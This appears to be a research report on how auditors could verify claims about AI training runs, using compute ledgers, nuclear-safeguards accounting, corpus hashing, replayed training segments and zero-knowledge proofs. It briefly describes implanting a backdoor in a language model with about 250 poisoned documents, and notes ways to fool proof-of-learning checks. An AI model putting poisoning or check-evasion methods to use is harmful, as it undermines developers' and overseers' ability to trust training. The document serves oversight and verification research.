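| 30% | Margin that EU guidelines allow in reported compute | 4.5 trillion |
| 6% | Gap between the simple and detailed formulas for Llama 3.1 405B | 900 billion |
| 1–2% | Daily swing in Meta's training speed | 150–300 billion |
| 1% | Utilisation lost to chip failures | 150 billion |
| 0.3% | Variation between the runs of O'Brien and colleagues | 50 billion |

An estimate usually contains several errors at once. If they are independent, some will push it up while others pull it down, so the total is smaller than their sum:

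combined σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

The formula squares each error, so the largest one dominates the total. Errors of 5%, 3% and 1% combine to 5.9%. Eliminating the 1% error would lower that only to 5.8%, while halving the 5% error would lower it to 4.0%.

For the hypothetical run, utilisation is the largest source of error. If an auditor knows only that it lies between 20% and 60%, with every value equally likely, the standard deviation is 29% of the midpoint. The auditor could instead measure the training speed on the developer's own cluster. The next table compares the two approaches, using invented but plausible figures for the smaller errors.

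| Source of error | Utilisation assumed from the usual range | Speed measured on the developer's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation or speed | 29% | 1.5% |
| Arithmetic per token | 3% | None |
| Useful share of the billed time | 5% | 2% |
| Billed hours | 1% | 1% |
| Combined σ | 30% | 2.7% |
| Combined σ in tokens | 4.4 trillion | 400 billion |
| Detection threshold | 14.6 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

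If the auditor assumes a utilisation figure, the developer would have to double its token count before the check could reliably detect the discrepancy. Measuring the training speed in a test run lowers that threshold by a factor of 11. The auditor measures tokens per second directly and multiplies by the useful running time, so the calculation doesn't need the chip's peak speed or the amount of arithmetic per token. An error in either figure would affect the test run and the full run equally.

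The test has to use the same code, number of chips, batch size and length of text as the real run, and the auditor should repeat it if any of these changed partway through. It should also last a full day. A few hundred steps of the hypothetical run take only about ten minutes, and if the speed varies with the time of day, a test at noon could be off by about 1%. Even with these precautions, the detection threshold is 1.3 trillion tokens, almost 9% of the run.

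### Errors that do not average out

Repeating a measurement helps only with errors that change from one measurement to the next. Suppose an auditor checks each of 22 days of training separately, and each day's estimate has a random error of 5%. The average over all 22 days has a random error of about 1%. But if the auditor also used a utilisation that was 5% too high, every daily estimate would be 5% too high and so would the average. For *n* measurements with both kinds of error:

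σ of the average = √(shared error² + random error² ÷ *n*)

A shared error can be much larger than the random error, as the runs described by O'Brien and colleagues show. Their training used about 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the usual 6, mainly because of recomputation. Their published utilisation of 56% includes the repeated work, while the model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which excludes it, was only about 41%. An auditor who combined the 56% figure with the usual 6 FLOP would estimate 763 billion tokens for a run that processed 550 billion, which is 39% too high. Averaging over ten runs would cut the random error from 0.3% to about 0.1% but would not reduce the 39% error.

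Estimates from the bill and the electricity meter may agree closely and still both be wrong if they rely on the same assumed utilisation.

### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. At each plant, the operator tracks what comes in and goes out and periodically measures what is there. Any gap is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

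MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The operator and the inspectors compare MUF with its standard deviation, σMUF, which combines the errors in all four measurements. How they interpret MUF depends on the type of plant. At a reactor or a fuel store, the material stays in sealed units that inspectors can count, so MUF should be zero and any other figure needs investigating. Some MUF is normal at a reprocessing plant, because the plant dissolves spent fuel to separate out the plutonium and the inspectors must rely on measurements of volume and concentration.

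The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) recounts a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Measurement errors at such plants were around 1%, while 8 kg is only about 0.1% of the plutonium passing through Rokkasho in a year. With one stocktake a year, the detection threshold is 3.29σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. This comes to 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. An alarm would sound at a measured shortfall of half the threshold, 123 kg, which is still about 15 significant quantities.

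The IAEA still lists 1% as the expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing, a value it set in the 1970s. Reliably detecting a loss of 8 kg at Rokkasho would require an uncertainty of about 0.03%.

More frequent stocktakes help because each one covers less plutonium. If Rokkasho took stock every month and this added no error, the threshold for detecting a loss within one month would be about 20 kg. This monthly threshold is useful for detecting a single large removal, which inspectors call abrupt diversion. It is less useful for detecting protracted diversion, a series of small removals, when the loss is spread over the whole year. The threshold for the annual total would be about 71 kg if the monthly errors were independent, and still 246 kg if they all came from the same badly calibrated instrument.

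The same approach would help with a training run. The hypothetical cluster processes about 667 billion tokens a day. If an auditor could account for each day's cluster time to within 1%, the daily detection threshold would be about 22 billion tokens, or 47 minutes of training. An undeclared dataset of 50 billion tokens would be easy to detect if the developer trained on it in one day, but very hard to detect if the developer spread the training across all 22 days.

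### The worst-measured part of the ledger

At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks. By 1994, material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities, most of which turned out to be this powder. The operator had an instrument for measuring the stuck powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg, so inspectors couldn't rule out that 8 kg, one significant quantity, was missing. According to Lyman, the operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that it had reduced MUF to less than 10 kg.

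A compute ledger also contains small errors. In the earlier example, the hypothetical developer rented 17.7 million GPU-hours and could explain 10.2 million of them. The table adds an invented error to each explanation.

| Declared use | GPU-hours (millions) | Error | Error in GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 4.4 | 10% | 0.44 |
| Failures and restarts | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Writing synthetic text | 3.9 | 50% | 1.95 |
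| Failed experiments | 1.4 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Total | 10.2 | | 2.1 |

The detection threshold for this ledger is 7.0 million GPU-hours, while a second full run would need only 4.4 million. Perfect records of the main run would lower the threshold only to 6.9 million, because nearly all the error comes from other sources. Measuring the synthetic text to within 10% would lower it to 3.1 million, enough to detect a second run reliably. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the side projects, even though the lineage claim is about the main run.

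### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

Nuclear inspectors who doubt a plant's accounts can measure the plutonium again. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often does this when findings are ambiguous, though it takes time and money. An auditor can't remeasure past GPU-hours, because computing leaves only records and output. The nearest equivalent is to repeat part of the training, which requires the developer to have kept the files needed to do so.

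Plutonium is also hard to copy, so if a plant's plutonium is all there, nobody has taken any. Text can be copied any number of times, and 15 trillion tokens fit on a few hard drives. Baker and colleagues conclude that computing is much better suited to this kind of accounting than data, partly because it takes up far more physical space.

Nuclear inspectors measure the dangerous substance itself, whereas GPU-hours are only an indirect measure of the training text. A compute ledger can therefore balance perfectly even if one text was replaced with another of the same size.

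Finally, nobody has defined a significant quantity of text. Nuclear inspectors use 8 kg for plutonium, although that figure is open to argument. For text, the amount would depend on the subject, how concentrated the material is, and the size of the model. A thousand detailed laboratory protocols could matter more than a billion tokens of news about epidemics.

A better way to find small amounts of text may be to adapt the nuclear rules for sealed units. If the developer recorded a hash of every training file, an auditor could count the files as inspectors count fuel rods, and would expect no discrepancy. Even one small extra file would need an explanation.

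### How much text is at issue

Training the hypothetical model on an extra billion tokens would take about 295 GPU-hours, or roughly two minutes on the whole cluster, and would read 4 GB from storage. The detection threshold with a measured speed is 1,300 times larger.

The filtering study shows that a billion tokens is a lot of specialist text. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless facts from the same fields as a stand-in. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. When questions about the unwanted topics didn't show the possible answers together, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would achieve.

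If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 42 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens. The true figure may be higher, since long documents are more likely to contain two of the terms. But much of the removed text was harmless. In a sample from the last stage of training, even a more selective version of the filter removed an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a news story about oil prices, because both mentioned COVID-19. So the text that taught the unwanted biology probably came to well under 42 billion tokens.

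To test how much specialist text it would take to undo the filtering, the researchers also trained the filtered models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, a total of 305 million tokens over two passes. The models still largely lacked the unwanted knowledge, so a few hundred million tokens may not be enough for a model of that size. A larger model might learn more from the same papers, but the study didn't test one.

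The table shows what these amounts would cost in the hypothetical run:

| Text | Tokens | GPU-hours | Time on the whole cluster | Storage reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents of 2,000 tokens each | 500,000 | 0.15 | Less than 0.1 seconds | 2 MB |
| Biology papers used to test the filtered models | 305 million | 90 | 40 seconds | 1.2 GB |
| One billion extra tokens | 1 billion | 295 | 2 minutes | 4 GB |
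| Pretraining text the filter removed | About 42 billion | 12,400 | 1.5 hours | 168 GB |
| The same share of 15 trillion tokens | 1.26 trillion | 372,000 | 45 hours | 5 TB |

Only the last row comes close to the threshold of 1.3 trillion. If the developer had trained on that much undeclared text on top of the declared 15 trillion tokens, the check would catch it a little over nine times in ten. But a developer that skips the filter doesn't need to train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens, 550 billion, by repeating some of the text that remained after filtering, so the totals matched despite the difference in the models' knowledge.

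The first row refers to backdoors, which are a different kind of risk from hazardous knowledge. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. In 2025, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that about 250 documents can implant one. In their experiments, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. 250 documents would not teach a model virology, but they would make it false to say that the developer used nothing else, and no measurement of totals could detect them.

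More intrusive tests can detect much smaller discrepancies, but they also miss very small additions. Choi and colleagues trained a small language model on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In one experiment, they added undeclared computer code between two checkpoints. The code equalled 5% of the text in that interval, or about 0.3% of the whole run. The weights changed by an unusual amount over the interval, and repeating the declared training confirmed the discrepancy. A separate test, which measures how well the model has memorized its declared text, did not detect the code because the verifier didn't know what undeclared text to test for. The researchers say their methods can't yet detect small additions such as backdoors.

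### Which false claims the checks would catch

The checks work well against claims that misstate the amount of computing several times over. The clearest case is a training run that never happened, such as when a developer relabels an old model and says it trained a new one on filtered text. If the provider's records show chip use far below 4.4 million GPU-hours, even a crude estimate of the computing the run would need is enough to disprove the claim.

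A model much bigger than declared is also hard to miss. Training a 405-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one takes almost six times as much compute for the same number of tokens, and each checkpoint takes up about 5.7 TB instead of 1 TB. The compute and storage records, which are fairly separate, would both be far from the declared values.

Whether the checks can detect a corpus several times larger than declared depends on what the auditor knows about utilisation. Suppose a developer declares 15 trillion tokens but trains on 75 trillion. Even if the actual run reached 60% utilisation, an auditor working from the bill and the declared token count would calculate only 12%, well below the usual range. If the developer trained on 45 trillion tokens, the calculated figure would be 20%, just inside the range. A very efficient developer could therefore train on three times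 as much text as it declared and appear only to be inefficient. The auditor could easily detect this by measuring the training speed.

Detecting smaller additions requires the better check, which uses a measured speed. With it, the auditor would detect an extra 10%, or 1.5 trillion tokens, about 98% of the time, but an extra 1% only about 10% of the time, which is hardly better than the 5% false-alarm rate for an honest developer.

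### Honest events that set off alarms

Filtering training data can itself cause a discrepancy. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive filter used 0.83% as much arithmetic as training one model. But a complete filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours they calculate for training. An auditor who allowed only 0.83% for filtering would find a large unexplained residual and might suspect the developer of hidden training. The share would probably be smaller for a larger model, because the compute needed to filter a dataset doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on it.

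Discrepancies from other innocent causes vary widely in size. K2-Horizon's longest rollback was about 2% of one model's training, which is below the hypothetical run's alarm level of 4.4%, while the gap in DeepSeek's training on long texts was sixfold. Both are easy to explain if the developer kept its settings and logs, so an auditor should ask about such causes before calculating whether a discrepancy is significant.

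How many false alarms to accept depends on what happens after an alarm. Lyman, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the nuclear standard of 5% was too lenient on missed diversions, and that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 people would tolerate more false alarms for better detection. More false alarms are reasonable if an alarm leads to a few questions, but a developer that could lose a contract or have to stop training would want much stronger evidence.

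An auditor can set different alarm levels for different responses. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then investigating the suspicious site or activity more closely, and only then using more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some of its clusters during the investigation. For the hypothetical run, the auditor might ask questions about any excess above 4.4% but accuse the developer only if it fails to explain a much larger one.

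Small discrepancies can also become detectable when added up over several periods. Nuclear inspectors keep a running total of material unaccounted for (MUF) because random errors tend to cancel while a steady loss accumulates. If a developer's residual were one standard deviation too high in each of eight quarters, no single quarter would raise an alarm, but the eight-quarter total would be 2.8 standard deviations too high. Before treating this as evidence of hidden training, the auditor should rule out a shared error, such as the same wrong utilisation figure in every quarter.

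A discrepancy can be worth investigating even when its cause is innocent. In March 2005, accountants at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant noticed that less plutonium was arriving in a tank than the records of incoming fuel implied. A pipe had been leaking for about eight months, and some 190 kg of plutonium had collected on the floor below, as Lyman recounts. Several of the plant's safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the discrepancy was the first sign of the leak.

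## What matching numbers cannot rule out

Suppose the hypothetical run passes every check. The provider confirms 4.4 million GPU-hours, the job records cover 22.5 days, the storage system delivered about 60 TB, and each checkpoint is about 1 TB. An auditor could then be fairly confident that a 70-billion-parameter model processed about 15 trillion tokens. But the figures would be the same if the developer had trained on 15 trillion tokens of unfiltered text.

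Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model to benefit society and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

Checking more totals doesn't help show which text the developer used, even if the totals are independent. Each total is about as likely to match if the developer used one text as if it used another (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so an auditor who began at even odds between two texts would still be at roughly even odds after every total had matched.

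### Other gaps in the totals

The same bill is consistent with a range of token counts, because utilisation could plausibly have been higher or lower. Short training stages after pretraining are too small to notice in any total.

A GPU-hour total also does not show what the work was for. The hypothetical developer attributes 10²⁴ FLOP to failed experiments in its ledger, but the same amount of compute could train the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2.4 trillion tokens. Job records can confirm that the work took place, but the developer chooses how to label it. Even a genuine experiment can affect the released model if, for example, the experimental model is later used to generate some of the training text.

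The totals for a run don't show whether it started from random weights or from an already trained model, because both need the same arithmetic per token. An already trained model may have learned from text that never passed through the declared data loader. Many developers build on existing models for good reasons, so the auditor's concern is whether they declared it. Shavit suggests requiring developers to generate the starting weights with a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that an inspector can reproduce them.

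### Why totals still deter some false claims

For claims about the amount of training, these gaps are smaller in practice than they appear, because a false total has to match the other records in timing as well as amount. The hypothetical run would save about 270 checkpoints, one every two hours. The storage system, the scheduler and a power meter would each record when training stopped and restarted, so a false account would have to match all of them on every day of the run.

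More records also involve more people and firms. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among six largely independent layers of verification. They consider these programmes ready to implement, though their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. In a hypothetical case where 20 people know about a false claim and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. With five people, the chance is about 10%.

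A check doesn't have to be perfect to change a developer's behaviour. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", meaning a developer that would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply. In a simple model, such a developer makes a false claim only if

chance of exposure < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If a developer would lose nine times as much from exposure as it would gain by going undetected, a 10% chance of exposure is enough to deter it. Shavit adds that a developer must commit to its account without knowing which tests it will face. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

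Matching records are good evidence against a tripled token count or a training run that never happened. They are much weaker evidence against swapping one dataset for another of the same size, because the cloud provider, the storage company and the electricity supplier would all still report accurately. Nobody outside the developer would need to know about the swap, so unless the auditor could check the data's content, deterrence would depend on the few people who chose and loaded it.

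### Fixing the corpus before training

To check content, the auditor needs a fixed version of the corpus. The developer can fix the version by publishing a hash of the corpus before training. For a large corpus, the usual method is a Merkle tree. Software hashes every file, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value, the root, remains. Changing any token changes the root. With about 2,800 files, as in the Apertus corpus, the developer could prove that a file belongs to the corpus that was hashed by supplying about 12 other hashes, without handing over the rest of the text.

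The date of the hash matters, because a developer that publishes it after the run can choose which corpus to hash. Choi and colleagues also tie the corpus to the training itself by deriving the random seed from it:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the model is trained on the documents. Changing one character in any document would change both completely, which makes it very hard to find a second corpus that fits the same checkpoints.

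A hash shows only that the corpus existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. The auditor still has to read samples of the text to find out whether the filter worked. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking fine-tuning, explicitly excludes from its scope harmful data that the trainer has openly committed to.

The auditor can then match the committed files to the names in an object-level access log. Rehashing the stored files confirms that those names refer to the committed text, provided the log shows that nobody overwrote the files in the meantime.

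*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a more detailed record, a ledger that lists the documents used in each training step and a hash of the resulting weights. Its entries are linked by hashes, much like CloudTrail's. But the developer writes the entries, and Xia and colleagues point out that making later changes to a record detectable doesn't make the record true.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap that could supply similar evidence if placed on the storage link. But a loader can read a document and then skip it, so even a complete record of deliveries does not prove that every delivered document was used in training.

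### Repeating part of the training

The best evidence that a model learned from the declared text comes from training on that text again and getting the same weights. Shavit calls the material needed for this a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and a series of checkpoints.

In Shavit's proposal, software built into the chips would save a hash of the weights in memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that explained each saved hash. Both sides would check the transcript on a cluster they trusted, so the developer's data would stay private. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need roughly 770 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by an owner of 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that this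 kind of logging was one to five years away. The logging is designed for large runs, so it could miss a short later stage of training.

An auditor with a transcript doesn't have to repeat the whole run. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, trains on the declared batches and compares the result with the later one. Ordinary chips don't reproduce training exactly, so Choi and colleagues measure the error relative to how far the weights moved:

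relative error = distance between repeated and reported weights ÷ average distance moved in the segment

The average covers both the repeated and the reported training. A small error means the declared text explains the change in the weights.

This check is far more sensitive to a skipped filter than any comparison of totals. If the developer trained on unfiltered text throughout, almost every batch would contain undeclared documents, so repeating one segment should be enough to reveal it. Repeating a two-hour segment of the hypothetical run would take about 16,500 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of the original compute.

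Random sampling works less well if the undeclared text is concentrated in one place. If it were in only one of the run's 270 or so segments, repeating ten segments chosen at random would find it less than 4% of the time. Choi and colleagues therefore look for segments where the weights moved unusually far and repeat those first.

Compute totals are useful again here because a developer would need computing power to construct a false transcript, and Baker and colleagues note that compute accounting limits how much it could have used. This limit isn't enough on its own. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers found ways to pass an early version of the check, called proof-of-learning, with less computing power than honest training requires.

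A transcript also requires the developer to keep checkpoints that it might otherwise delete to save space. To reduce this storage, *SciCheck* commits to each epoch's checkpoints with a single Merkle root and keeps only the segments chosen for checking.

### Testing what the model remembers

Repeating segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test that can cover the whole run. It relies on the tendency of language models to predict a text unusually well just after training on it. For a document and a checkpoint, the test calculates:

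memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the document

If the transcript is accurate, memorisation of a document should be highest at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on it. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and in Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

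Testing 1% of the text would take about 1.3% of the original run's compute, or 57,000 GPU-hours for the hypothetical run. This doesn't include repeating any segments.

The test is good at finding declared text that the model never saw. In the GPT-2 experiments, it could distinguish honest segments from ones that left out as little as 5% of the declared text. But it is poor at finding undeclared text, as the experiment with undeclared code showed.

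A filtering claim may be an exception. If the developer kept the documents that the filter removed, the auditor could run the test on them and look for memorisation that shouldn't be there. Choi and colleagues did not try this, and similar documents in the filtered corpus could make the result harder to interpret.

They describe their tests as a first proposal rather than a proven method. Any check that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a corpus that differs in only a few documents. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist in advance. It also requires the developer to show the auditor its data, code and weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adds that models may not always memorise recent text.

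### Making training repeat exactly

Much of the later work tries to make training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor can compare hashes instead of judging whether two sets of weights are close enough. This is difficult because computers round the result of each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different answer, and different chips use different orders.

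Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate at higher precision and record some of its rounding decisions for the auditor to copy. This gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, for models with 23 million and 117 million parameters. If the trainer's and auditor's final hashes differ, they can find the first disputed step by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. With a hash for every step, this would take about 20 comparisons for a run of 940,000 steps. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run first, which would require far too much computation for a large model.

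Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made every training step independently checkable in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens and released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single step on one ordinary machine and get exactly the same result, because the software fixes the order in which it processes documents and adds numbers. Repeating all 80,957 steps on one machine isn't practical, so they plan for many volunteers to check different steps.

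The run used 48 H100s for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. The simple formula gives an implied utilisation of only about 3%, partly because arithmetic in a fixed order is slower. An auditor with only the bill and the token count would find this run very suspicious, even though it is among the easiest to check.

*Training Witnesses* describes a faster system that carries some risk. It records a hash of the data and a compact summary of the weights at every step, then repeats about 1% of the steps. In tests, it almost always detected added, removed or replaced text in amounts large enough to poison a model. It also lets an auditor check whether the training included a particular document, which is close to what an auditor needs to verify a filtering claim. In a test on two chips with a model of 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by up to 19%. Its practical version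 assumes that the developer can't tamper with a protected program on its own machines.

Fine-tuning needs a similar check. Xia and colleagues have the trainer seal its records before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor repeats *s* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is:

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) ÷ C(*N*, *s*)

If an auditor repeats 10 of 200 training steps, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one false step is 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are, and 41% if ten are. Xia and colleagues also tested checking mainly the steps with unusual reported errors or weight changes. This cut the audit time needed for the same chance of picking a false step by 49% and 67% in two settings. In another, where the false steps did not look unusual, it increased the time by 38%.

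Sampling covers only the steps on the developer's list. To find a stage missing from the list, the auditor should compare the hash of the released model with the hash of the last declared checkpoint. Even a few seconds of further training would change the hash. Merging checkpoints or converting the weights to another number format would also change it, so the developer would have to declare those steps for the auditor to repeat.

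### Proofs that keep the data secret

Most of these methods require the developer to reveal its data or weights to someone. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can then ask questions about either. But *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking training by repeating it, describes current proof systems as computationally demanding and hard to use for routine training of large models.

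*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that needs less computation because it proves only random samples of the arithmetic. Before training, the developer commits to hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the model. During training, the chips hash intermediate results while network taps hash the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks a step, and the developer repeats it and proves that randomly chosen results are correct. Sampling 4,605 results would almost certainly reveal an error that affects at least 1% of the results in that step.

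The design includes a proof specifically for checking filtering. The developer commits to a limit on the share of the data that a public classifier flags, then uses a random sample to prove that the dataset stays within it. If the classifier flagged none of 30,000 sampled documents, the auditor could be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 0.01% of the whole corpus. A corpus of 410 million documents, as in the filtering study, could still contain about 41,000 that the classifier would flag. The result also depends on how well the classifier recognises hazardous text.

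Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would raise the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B by about 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the increase comes from making the arithmetic exactly repeatable. The developer would also have to store the weights from every recent step, which takes about 81 TB per 100 steps.

These estimates are for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, which seems optimistic given their list of 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in zero knowledge, which nobody has done for a full language model using the chips' ordinary arithmetic. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

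The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. Chips also make occasional silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and an auditor would need a way to distinguish these errors from deliberate changes.

### Evidence for each gap

An auditor doesn't need all of these methods. For a skipped filter, the most practical combination today is probably a corpus hash made before training and a few repeated segments. Other gaps need different evidence:

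| Gap | Evidence that would narrow it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Different text of the same size | Corpus hash made before the run, file-level read records and repeated segments | Text confined to a few segments |
| Unknown utilisation | Speed test on the developer's own cluster | Differences below about 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Computing described as experiments | Job records, configuration files and saved outputs | Whether any output influenced the released model |
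| Small later training stages | Hash of the released model matched to the last declared checkpoint, and repeated fine-tuning steps | False steps that the sample misses |
| Starting weights from an undeclared run | Seed committed in advance, and a repeat of the first segment | Whether later segments are genuine |
| Hazardous text that the filter missed | Samples of the committed corpus, read by the auditor or a classifier | Rare documents, and text the classifier doesn't recognise |
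| Training on an undeclared cluster | Records from every supplier, a register of chip owners and whistleblowers | Clusters that nobody reports |
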